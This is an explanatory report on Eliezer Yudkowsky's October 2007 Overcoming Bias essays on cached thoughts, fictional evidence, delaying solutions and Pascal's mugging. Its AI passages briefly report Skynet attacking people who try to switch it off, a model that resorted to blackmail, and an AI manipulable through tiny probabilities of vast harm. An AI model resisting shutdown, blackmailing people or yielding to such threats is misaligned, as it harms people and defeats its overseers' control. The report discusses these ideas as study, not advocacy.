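# Overcoming Bias in October 2007: Cached Thoughts, Pascal's Mugging and Torture vs. Dust Specks

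## The blog, its two main authors and the ideas the posts assume

Overcoming Bias is a blog about systematic mistakes in people's thinking. The economist Robin Hanson started it in November 2006. In October 2007 it was still a group blog, and its two main authors were Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence. Five of the posts Yudkowsky wrote that month still circulate on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of the blog. Three are about answers people give before they have done any thinking. The other two, "Pascal's Mugging" and "Torture vs. Dust Specks", use absurdly large numbers to test the rule that people should make decisions by multiplying how likely each outcome is by how much it matters, then adding up the results.

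Hanson put up the first posts on 20 November 2006, and Yudkowsky joined on the third day. LessWrong's wiki page *Overcoming Bias* lists the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Guy Kahane and the programmer Hal Finney among the early contributors. Hanson recalls starting to blog at about the time he became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. The tie was close enough that at least one regular reader called Overcoming Bias the institute's blog.

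The contributors never quite settled how to define bias. In the first week, Bostrom proposed defining it as a non-rational factor that pushes beliefs systematically in one direction. Hanson preferred "cheaply avoidable error". Yudkowsky wanted to start from the patterns of error that psychologists had observed, since there are so many ways to be wrong. The disagreement matters for the two puzzles about large numbers because both depend on intuitions that some readers will consider mistakes and others will consider values.

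### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He came to the subject late. *Robin D. Hanson*, a short biography from the university, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He is best known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on an event and the price serves as a forecast. In *Discover Your Inner Economist*, his colleague Tyler Cowen repeats a remark by Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist. Caplan said that when a typical economist describes new research, he thinks "maybe" and forgets it, but when Hanson does, he thinks "impossible" and then thinks about it for years.

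Hanson often argued, for example, that the United States should halve its medical spending, and he relied on an experiment by the RAND Corporation. RAND had assigned people to health plans at random and found that those who paid part of the cost used less care, with little effect on their health. That same October, Marginal Revolution (2007), the blog that Cowen writes with another of Hanson's colleagues, Alex Tabarrok, reported a challenge from the economist John Nyman. Only 0.4 percent of the adults on the free plan had dropped out, against 6.7 percent on the cost-sharing plans, and Nyman suspected that the dropouts were people who had just fallen seriously ill. The RAND researchers replied within the month that they had designed the experiment to avoid this problem, and that other studies had since found the same result. Marginal Revolution's *RAND Hits Back* (2007) judged the reply a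 decisive win for RAND.

Hanson also had an argument for why anyone should care about bias, which Econlib (2007) summarised that August. People who disagree with you are usually more right than you think, so you may well be wrong about your favourite cause. You should reduce the chance of error before you commit to it, which makes overcoming bias the first cause. Neither Cowen nor the Econlib blogger accepted this. As stated, the argument does seem to prove too much, since a person could keep reducing the chance of error forever and never commit to anything.

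Yudkowsky had a more specific reason. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he wanted to make sure that machines smarter than people would be safe. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* reports that he never attended college, and describes his beliefs as preposterous and his thinking as stubbornly original. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book on global catastrophes, makes the link between AI and human error plain. It argues that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, since even greedy companies and reckless scientists need a world in which to pursue their aims, so whoever does destroy it will probably be surprised to have done so.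 On this view, studying catastrophe includes studying how intelligent people fool themselves.

Yudkowsky was trying to overcome writer's block by publishing a post a day, according to Maxwell's *Summaries of LessWrong Posts from 2007*. Maxwell also passes on Yudkowsky's explanation for his frequent mentions of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. Yudkowsky said that he drew his lessons about rationality from his own experience, that he had spent his time with transhumanists, and that he was not trying to make converts.

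Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about AI and debated it at length on the blog in late 2008. In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering a company whose tools would all improve one another. He argued that, historically, such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

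### October 2007

Yudkowsky published 30 posts in October, according to the archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The five that matter for this report are below, each with its number of comments on that site.

| Date | Post | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Cached Thoughts | 94 |
| 16 October | The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence | 62 |
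| 17 October | Hold Off On Proposing Solutions | 52 |
| 19 October | Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities | 354 |
| 30 October | Torture vs. Dust Specks | 630 |

The dates are in Universal Time, as another page of the archive, GreaterWrong (2007), shows. For American readers, the posts dated the 16th, 17th and 30th went up the evening before.

In the first week of October, Yudkowsky wrote about how people defend conclusions they have already reached, in posts such as "A Rational Argument" and "Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points". Between the 20th and the 24th he wrote about why explanations fail to get through to their audience. The two puzzles about large numbers, "Pascal's Mugging" and "Torture vs. Dust Specks", are a little removed from these themes, and readers argued about them far more. They received about three in ten of the roughly 3,200 comments on his October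 posts, though some of those comments date from many years later.

Hanson also posted on 30 October, the date of "Torture vs. Dust Specks", returning to an old proposal in *Double Or Nothing Lawsuits, Ten Years On*. His original essay, *Double or Nothing Lawsuits*, dates from 30 October 1997 and starts from a neighbour's loud party that does you $50 worth of harm. Nobody will spend thousands of dollars on lawyers to recover $50, so the law does nothing to discourage loud parties. Hanson would let you enter your claim in an official lottery as many times as you like, with even odds each time of doubling it or losing it. After ten rounds, you have a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding a claim for $51,200, which is worth taking to court, and otherwise you have nothing. A neighbour who knows this has a reason to settle early for about $50. In the 2007 post, Hanson said the few reactions he had heard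 in ten years were mostly negative. People did not seem to want the law to discourage small harms, and he asked why they then want it to discourage large ones.

An ordinary reader, nameandnature, was working through the archives about a year later and recommended "Cached Thoughts" among other posts. He found Yudkowsky clear and incisive, and thought the posts worth reading even for someone who considered the ideas about AI silly. But he complained that Yudkowsky, being self-taught, needed his commenters to tell him when he was covering old ground or had missed the standard objections. He also warned himself that he tended to latch on to clever people and align his beliefs with theirs.

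### How the texts changed

When LessWrong opened in 2009, Yudkowsky and other contributors moved there and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky's posts moved with him. In 2015 his institute published a large selection of them as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which is free at Read the Sequences. The book's introduction defines a cognitive bias more broadly than Bostrom had. It counts any systematic failing in the way people naturally think, whether the failing leads them to false beliefs or costs them something else within their reach, such as happiness.

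Some of the posts' wording has changed since 2007. An early commenter on the essay about fictional evidence wonders why Yudkowsky was talking to venture capitalists about the singularity, but the current essay does not mention venture capitalists. In it, journalists ask whether the future will be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.* The 2007 version most likely told the story differently. Hanson's site, Overcoming Bias, is little help in checking, because its copy of "Hold Off On Proposing Solutions" is also the revised text, with book-style footnotes. A comment under that copy repeats one of Yudkowsky's jokes about people who know how to build an AI, but in the comment they cannot play the guitar or juggle, while in the current essay they cannot build an optical character recogniser. The comment may be quoting the original line or parodying it. The arguments seem unchanged, but some of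 the old comments reply to sentences that are no longer in the essays.

### Expected utility

Hanson's lottery is a convenient way into the arithmetic behind both puzzles. One chance in 1,024 of a $51,200 claim is worth, on average, $51,200 ÷ 1,024 = $50, exactly what the complaint was worth at the start. Economists call this average the expected value. Expected utility is the same sum with money replaced by utility, a number that says how good or bad an outcome is for a given agent or moral view. If an action can lead to outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and those outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, u₃, then

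expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

and the rule is to choose the action with the highest total. A 1-in-10 chance of saving 100 lives counts as 0.1 × 100 = 10 lives. It ties with saving ten people for certain and loses to saving eleven.

The example assumes that the hundredth life adds as much utility as the first, but the rule does not require this. If utility is bounded, meaning that it has a maximum and a minimum that no outcome can pass, each further life must eventually add less, and small chances of enormous gains lose most of their appeal.

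One argument for following the rule is that it works in the long run, because someone who takes many independent gambles will end up close to the average. This argument works well for insurance companies but badly for extreme cases. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ units of value. This has the same expected value as a certainty of 10²⁰ units, but treating the two as equivalent is counter-intuitive. Nobody will live through enough rounds of the gamble to expect to win even once. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a different argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. But the theorem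 leaves the shape of that function open, so it doesn't imply that 100 lives are worth ten times as much as ten.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The rule also requires probabilities, and for some claims there are no past cases to count. In "Pascal's Mugging", for example, a stranger claims to have magical powers from outside our universe. Judging such a claim requires a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. Yudkowsky had already introduced his readers to one way of assigning priors in "Occam's Razor", posted on 26 September, two weeks before his *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007).

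Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures how simple a description is by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a low K, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the full list will reproduce them.

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, turned this into a method of prediction in the 1960s. His method treats every hypothesis as a program that prints out observations. A program of K bits gets a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ, because that is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the prior, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The method discards every program whose output contradicts the data, then averages the predictions of the rest, weighted by their priors. If the data so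 far are 0101010101, "repeat 01 forever" and "repeat 01 five times, then print zeros" both fit, but the second program is longer and carries less weight.

Solomonoff induction is an ideal that nobody can run, since no program can compute K for every input. K also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. It matters more for the mugging that K measures the length of the program, not the size of its output, so a universe with a trillion galaxies need not have a lower prior than a universe with one.

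### Up-arrow notation

The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised a notation for numbers too large for ordinary exponents. Yudkowsky types Knuth's arrows as carets. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

One more layer of exponents gives 3^^4, which is 3 raised to the power of about 7.6 trillion. It has about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has around 80.

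Three arrows repeat the double-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987. This is a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion layers tall. The first four layers already give 3^^4. In "Torture vs. Dust Specks", 3^^^3 is the number of people who get a speck of dust in the eye. Every outcome there is certain, and the only question is how to add up the harms. The mugger's threat uses 3^^^^3, which has a fourth arrow and is vastly larger.

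All of these numbers have short descriptions. If a program to compute 3^^^^3 takes 100 characters, or 800 bits, mentioning the number in a hypothesis divides the prior by at most about 2⁸⁰⁰, a number of 241 digits. Dividing even 3^^4 by 2⁸⁰⁰ would remove only about 241 of its 3.6 trillion digits, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger than 3^^4. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* traces the problem for expected utility to the fact that the utilities an agent assigns can grow much faster than the probabilities shrink.

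## Three essays on answers that come before thinking

Before his essays on enormous numbers, Yudkowsky wrote three about how people often have an answer ready before they have thought about the question. The answer may come from a neighbour or a film, or it may be the first idea anyone had in a meeting. Each essay covers one of these cases.

### Looking answers up

*Cached Thoughts* starts from how slow the brain's parts are. Most neurons fire 10 to 20 times a second, and the fastest about 200. Neurology therefore has a "hundred-step rule", under which any operation a theory attributes to the brain must finish within 100 sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky asks how a programmer would cope with a hundred billion processors that slow. His answer is caching, or storing the results of old computations and looking them up next time. He calls it a good guess that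 most human thinking consists of such lookups. A cached thought is an answer recalled from memory, often taken from someone else, rather than worked out afresh.

The argument doesn't fully support the guess. Slow neurons make lookup attractive, but billions of them working at once can do plenty of fresh computation in a hundred steps, so their slowness doesn't show that lookup dominates. One commenter also thought caching was the wrong comparison, because it suggests that the brain stores its results intact. He preferred lossy compression, where the brain keeps a rough version and fills in the rest. But the essay's advice doesn't depend on the neuroscience, because people plainly do sometimes repeat things they have never examined.

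The main example is a man who wanted to remove the chimney from his house. Years earlier, a know-it-all neighbour had told him to knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop down a level, knock those out, and repeat. It didn't go well. The man later admitted that the neighbour knew little about such things, and he would probably have seen the problem if he had stopped to question the idea. Yudkowsky suspects that he would have been more careful with an idea of his own, because people assume that whoever gives them a conclusion has already thought it through. This is plausible, but the only support for it is a story Yudkowsky retold from memory and could no longer find.

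Yudkowsky's other examples are stock phrases. One is that death gives meaning to life, a common reply when someone mentions death. Another is that maybe the human species doesn't deserve to survive. He hears this from decent people when he raises the risk of human extinction, though they would never shoot their own child, who belongs to the species too. He suggests imagining that the phrase had just occurred to you for the first time, and asking how you would criticise it. He accepts that the standard answer may be the best one.

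One commenter defended the phrase about death. He said it had been a central idea in continental philosophy since Hegel, that people find it hard to understand because they are biased against dying, and that whether a thought is cached has no bearing on whether it is good. The last point is correct. But another reader replied that if only the greatest thinkers had thought the idea through, everyone else who believes it must hold it as a cached thought.

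A more practical objection was that nobody has time to work everything out again, so people can follow the instruction to think in only a small fraction of cases. The commenter who raised it proposed dividing the work. If 100 people each re-examine ten different cached thoughts, together they cover 1,000. If one in a hundred comes out differently, the group has only ten surprises to share, and everyone benefits from 1,000 checks after doing ten and hearing about ten. But it is hard to tell which surprises are corrections and which are new mistakes, since someone who is mistaken, like the neighbour with the chimney method, would presumably also report a discovery.

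A reader called mtraven thought that Yudkowsky had accidentally made the case for conservatism. If brains are too slow to reason much from first principles, people should pay attention to ideas that have stood the test of time, and perhaps even to their biases. Yudkowsky asked where ancient wisdom came from, if not from someone thinking. Another commenter answered that ideas also go through selection. A custom may survive because it works, even if people adopted it for bad reasons and nobody ever knew why it worked. He added that some ideas survive like parasites, without benefiting their hosts. This seems to me the right qualification to the essay. It also helps to sort the examples, because a method that builders have used for generations has been tested to some extent, unlike a neighbour's passing remark.

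### Treating films as evidence

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" explains what is wrong with starting from these stories, even though nobody claims they are true.

Part of the trouble is that stories have to entertain. Yudkowsky cites Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. That may be much more likely than heroes beating back an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Yudkowsky points to Hanson's December 2006 post "Biases of Science Fiction" for other distortions of this kind.

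Correcting for these distortions wouldn't be enough, because a story can't state a probability distribution. A forecaster can say that the stock market has a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling, but a novelist has to pick one outcome. Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with a hero who enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A commenter who had once tried to write a story by following the rules of a role-playing game doubted that probabilities were the issue. Yudkowsky replied that rolling dice to choose an outcome doesn't help, because the reader still sees only the outcome.

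The argument about *The Matrix* uses the same arithmetic of bits as the Solomonoff prior. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the future could go in 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ways, and in one of them AIs put people into capsules. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 98 bits to get down to four. The capsules then have one chance in four, and "yes or no?" is a sensible question. Another nine bits, each doubling the odds, would take the probability past 99%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find out which possibilities deserve attention, and someone who opens with "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that step.

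A bad starting point also affects the rest of the conversation. *The Matrix* brings to mind a long war between humans and machines, so people ask who will win instead of how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on the starting conditions. Yudkowsky compares the journalists' choice between *2001* and *A.I.* to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

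He also noticed that people use films as if they were history. They say "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they might use about a real war on another planet. They evidently don't take the films as prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake when someone argued that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't increase intelligence much, because the most advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* didn't seem very powerful. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about the abilities of someone who didn't exist. The novel could at most be weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

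He still saw value in science fiction. In the comments, he said that people who never read it tend to picture the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't seen a hundred other versions. Another commenter, who gave talks about self-replicating killing machines in space, had found that fiction can bias an audience in either direction. A vivid example can make people overestimate a risk, but some of his listeners stopped taking the risk seriously once they heard a reference to science fiction.

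### How the priming research has held up

Yudkowsky used research on priming to explain how a film could affect people who know it is made up. Priming means that seeing one thing makes related things come to mind more easily, and he had described the research on 10 October in *Priming and Contamination*. People who have just seen the word "water" are quicker to recognise "drink" as a word. In another experiment, the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked some people whether the average temperature in Germany was higher or lower than 5°C, and asked others the same question about 20°C. Those given the low figure then recognised words like "snow" faster, while those given the high figure were faster with words like "sun". In the essay on fiction, Yudkowsky asked how much havoc a two-hour film could cause if a glimpse of a word can have this effect.

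This research came into doubt in the decade after 2010, and LessWrong's page on priming now warns readers about it. The worst results concern social priming, the claim that small cues change people's later judgments and behaviour. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, by Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, covers 70 close replications of 49 findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of the replications, and only 12 (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction. All 12 were among the 18 replications run by teams that included at least one of the original authors.

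Anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, is much better supported. In a standard experiment, people guess how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing a figure that is far too low, such as 100, or far too high, such as 50,000. *Ok Google*, a study of data collection by voice assistant, reports that Many Labs 1, a large project that repeated well-known experiments, found the effect again.

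But Yudkowsky's claim that anchoring comes mostly from priming is less certain. On this account, someone who considers whether Germany averages 20°C calls up memories that fit the figure, and these push the estimate upwards. In 2014, *Anchoring Revisited* still described this as the accepted explanation. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a test that they considered the signature of the mechanism, and a fifth using another method, but none of the five found evidence of it. The experiments in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* leave priming a smaller role. A number alone or suggestive wording alone had little or no effect on estimates, but the two together shifted them.

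So the step from a single word to a two-hour film was always a guess, and the research behind it is now weaker than it looked in 2007. The rest of the essay doesn't depend on how films affect memory. A story still can't express uncertainty, and someone who asks about *The Matrix* still skips most of the possibilities.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who worry about AI have followed Yudkowsky in rejecting the comparison with *The Terminator*, but skluug, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks they are wrong. They usually object that the films show machines that hate humanity, whereas the real concern is an AI that harms people as a means to some other goal. But Skynet, the films' military AI, attacks because people try to switch it off and it sees them as a threat, which is almost exactly the real concern. skluug reduces the case for worry to two claims, that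 AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals, and both are in the film. He thinks it is dishonest, and likely to backfire, to tell an audience that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describe machines that wipe out humanity.

skluug does concede that the time travel is silly and that the war is too evenly matched, since humans wouldn't have much of a chance against a far more intelligent opponent. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, takes the middle position that such stories can serve as illustrations but not as arguments. That fits the 2007 essay fairly well. skluug never offers the film as evidence that AI is dangerous, and his two claims don't depend on it. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about tactics, since skluug expects the film to help people grasp the idea, while Yudkowsky expects it to make them picture robot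 armies.

In 2025 critics made Yudkowsky's complaint about fiction against his own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that one of the three parts consists entirely of a tale about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented company training an AI called Mink and, by their account, effectively no empirical research. Barnett and his co-authors have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world.

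Readers on the forum replied that logical arguments count as evidence too, and that some dangers may not show up until AI systems are very capable. I think this answers part of the charge. A parable can make an argument easier to follow, and the 2007 essay doesn't forbid that. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that the book's online appendix lists real incidents, such as a model that resorted to blackmail, though they read these as human failings rather than signs of an alien mind. But the story of Sable has the fault Yudkowsky found in science fiction. It follows a single path through the future in detail, and a reader who finds it convincing may forget how many others were possible.

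### Holding off on solutions

*Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* moves from answers people bring with them to answers they come up with too quickly. Most of its evidence comes from a passage in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, a 1988 book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Dawes credits Norman Maier, a psychologist who studied how groups solve problems, with the rule that a group should discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone proposes a solution. Maier gave groups this instruction because he had noticed that they start suggesting solutions immediately, that members then become attached to their own suggestions, and that better ones never come up.

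In the role-play that Dawes describes, three workers of differing ability rotate among three jobs on an assembly line. The most able worker, who is also the most dominant, wants to rotate because he fears boredom. The least able worker has gone along with this, although he does the harder jobs badly. An efficiency expert says that productivity would rise by 20% if each worker stayed on the job that suited his ability. The three discuss this with a fourth person, who plays the foreman. Groups without Maier's rule immediately start arguing about productivity versus boredom. Groups with the rule are much more likely to find a compromise, in which the two more able workers swap jobs and the third stays on the easiest one. This raises productivity by 19% and spares the most able worker most of the boredom.

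Dawes doesn't say how much more likely this was, or how many groups took part. At least one reader searched a copy of his book and found no mention of Maier, probably because later editions dropped the passage. Stratton (1992), in *An Effective Role-Playing Exercise for Teaching Requisite TQM Supervisory Attitudes/Behaviors*, traces the exercise to Maier's 1952 textbook, where it had a somewhat different purpose. Maier was interested in why workers resist change, and he contrasted supervisors who consult their workers with supervisors who try to sell them a decision. A group told to hold off on proposing solutions may do better partly because its foreman has stopped trying to sell it one.

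Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, does state the general result that when a leader delays what he calls "solution-mindedness", both the quality of the solution and the group's acceptance of it improve. He cites his own earlier work for this, including a 1962 paper with Allen Solem, but gives no figures. When a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked for newer research, the reply listed publications by Maier and his collaborators, none later than 1967. The rule may well be good advice, but this is thin support for something so widely quoted. Dawes said he had no objective way to judge whether the rule had helped the groups he led.

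Maier's review is more informative about how groups get stuck. He and his colleague Richard Hoffman counted the comments for and against each proposal in groups without a leader. The first proposal to receive 15 more favourable comments than unfavourable ones won about 85% of the time, regardless of its quality, and better ideas that came up later had little chance. In another experiment, they asked groups that had already reached a solution to find a second one, and the second tended to be better. Maier thought this was because the dominant member had got his way the first time and then stopped dominating. If so, asking for a second answer might work about as well as delaying the first.

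Some readers couldn't picture a discussion of a problem in which nobody mentions a solution. A systems engineer described how he does this with clients who arrive with a design in mind. He once handed a client his pen and asked if it solved their problem. They said no, and he asked how they knew. When someone answered that it didn't do a certain thing, he wrote that down as the first requirement and handed the pen back. Others recommended a softer version of the rule: write early ideas down, put them aside and return to the problem. This deals with the reasonable objection that a bad proposal can be useful, because people often discover what they need by seeing what is wrong with it.

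Yudkowsky thought the rule mattered most for hard problems, such as AI. He kept meeting people who thought they knew exactly how to build a general intelligence but didn't know how to build far simpler programs. Making an AI that is good for the world, which he called Friendly AI, is harder still, and he complained that most people think they have solved it within fifteen seconds. A commenter who worked in AI couldn't think of any colleague like this. Yudkowsky said he meant random people in Silicon Valley or in online chat rooms, though he suspected that even researchers might settle on a solution to Friendly AI too quickly.

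Yudkowsky's argument for waiting comes from his earlier post *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think* (3 October 2007). The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had asked 24 colleagues with competing job offers how likely they were to choose each one. On average, they gave their favourite a 66% chance, but 23 of the 24 went on to choose it. Yudkowsky concluded that once you can guess what your answer will be, you have probably already decided, and that if you can guess half a second after hearing the question, you have had only half a second to think intelligently about it.

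The study is too limited to support such a strong conclusion. It covers 24 people and one kind of decision, and it didn't measure how quickly anyone made up their mind. Some of them may have been thinking about their offers for weeks. Griffin and Tversky also pointed out that people are sometimes overconfident when they predict their own behaviour, citing a 1990 study by Robert Vallone and others. In that study, people who were at least 90% sure what they would do were wrong about a quarter of the time, so they changed their minds more often than they expected. It may still be true that people change their minds less often than they should, and Yudkowsky's advice depends only on that.

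Another commenter worried that the rule was the opposite of the usual warning against analysis paralysis. The best reply was that Maier's rule is about how to divide the time given to a problem, not how much time to give it. A group with an hour for a meeting can spend the first part on the problem and still finish on time. The reply works less well for Yudkowsky's version, since he does want people to take longer. But he says that even half a minute would be better than half a second, and a delay that short isn't paralysis. People can use "it needs more thought" to avoid answering, and by the end of the month Yudkowsky was complaining that commenters were doing this with the dust specks.

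## Pascal's mugging: tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Two days after his post advising readers to hold off on proposing solutions, Yudkowsky posted a problem he hadn't solved. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to live as if God exists. The post, now on LessWrong with its comments, ends with an appeal to any analytic philosophers reading it.

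### How the threat outgrows the doubt

The stranger is almost certainly lying, and Yudkowsky agrees that the prior for his story is tiny. Magic powers are easy to mention, but a full description has to cover the outer universe, its computers and the stranger's link to them. Suppose this takes K = 1,000 bits. The prior is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the stranger threatens to kill 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than are alive today, the expected number of deaths is 10⁻³⁰¹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁹¹, which is too small to justify paying him.

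If the mugger instead threatens 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people, writing the number takes two more zeros in the exponent, or 16 bits, which divides the prior by 65,536 and leaves about 10⁻³⁰⁶. But the number of people threatened grows by a factor of 10⁹⁹⁰, so the expected number of deaths rises to about 10⁶⁹⁴. Yudkowsky points out that with 3^^^^3 people, the prior could have as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters and still make no practical difference.

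Most people would laugh and walk away, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that actually calculated complexities and multiplied them by utilities. A chip runs its code without first checking that it's reasonable, as a human servant might with an absurd instruction. Somebody could try the mugging on such a machine as a joke, and it would give a tiny chance of 3^^^^3 deaths more weight than the whole Earth. Yudkowsky said he would rather doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. But he couldn't say what rule his intuition was following, so he couldn't give that rule to a machine.

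As a quick fix, he considered lowering the prior of any hypothesis that needs a lot of computing time or memory. This would defeat the mugger, whose story needs an astronomical amount of both. But it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation. He called the fix a hack and saw no reason to think that explanations that need more computation are less likely to be true.

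### Why opposite possibilities need not cancel

Several commenters thought the problem disappeared once you considered the opposite case, that the stranger might kill the people only if you do pay. Tom McCabe pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might conceivably save or destroy 3^^^^3 lives too, but people don't avoid typing it for that reason.

A similar reply works fairly well against Pascal's original wager. For every god who rewards believers there is a conceivable god who rewards only atheists, and if both rewards are infinite, neither outweighs the other. With finite stakes, the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal, because even a difference of 2 to the minus googolplex (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), multiplied by 3^^^^3, is still roughly 3^^^^3. An AI that computed the probabilities would have no reason to find them equal. The threat is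 also evidence, however weak, since people who say they will do something are a little more likely to do it than to do the opposite.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour has a modern Pascal try to cancel the risks of two shopping trips against each other. On the drive to one shop, he might collide with an envoy on the verge of a peace treaty. The other shop's bright orange packaging might put some future statesman in a rash mood. The mugger replies that a silly story on each side doesn't make the two stories equally likely.

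In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan defend a version of cancelling in which you may discount the mugger's offer if many other symmetric possibilities exist, as with the many possible gods. That seems a fair description of how a sensible person treats a story they can't assess, but an AI would still need a reason to treat the possibilities as symmetric when its calculations come out slightly uneven.

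Relying on strange possibilities to offset one another can also spoil ordinary decisions. In *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, mhampton (2025) imagines a friend giving you a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning $50 million, which is worth $5 on average. But we might live in a simulation whose operators punish gambling. If we count far-fetched possibilities as reasons not to pay the mugger, we also have to count this one as a reason not to accept the ticket.

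### Hanson's leverage penalty

Some commenters found larger threats less believable. Yudkowsky objected that an event isn't unlikely just because it would be terrible. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they couldn't dismiss the possibility just because it would kill so many people.

Hanson found a better reason for the doubt. He suggested assuming that what a random person says he can do is a poor guide to whether huge numbers of people get hurt. Yudkowsky missed the point until another commenter, Michael Vassar, said it was easy to prove. If 3^^^^3 people exist, at most a few can have sole control over the lives of all the others, so the chance that you are one of those few is roughly 1 in 3^^^^3.

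Yudkowsky later named this the leverage penalty. A claim that you control the fate of n people has its prior cut by 1/n, so with the 1,000-bit story the expected number of deaths is

10⁻³⁰¹ × (1/n) × n = 10⁻³⁰¹.

The n disappears, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

Vassar soon pointed out that the mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. If pigs matter morally but you could never have been one, the argument about which person you are likely to be doesn't obviously apply. Another commenter noted that the penalty isn't part of Solomonoff induction. The mugger could also promise to tell the people he simulates that they are powerless victims. You have received no such message, so if his story is true, you must be the one who decides.

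Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that troubled him most. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and when you refuse, he tears open the sky. With a prior of one in a googolplex, you would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to believe him. Your eyes deliver perhaps a million bits a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ in a century, so you still believe he is lying. Later, a colleague at your physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. They imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. That would give everyone on Earth too much influence, so you have to reject the equations as well.

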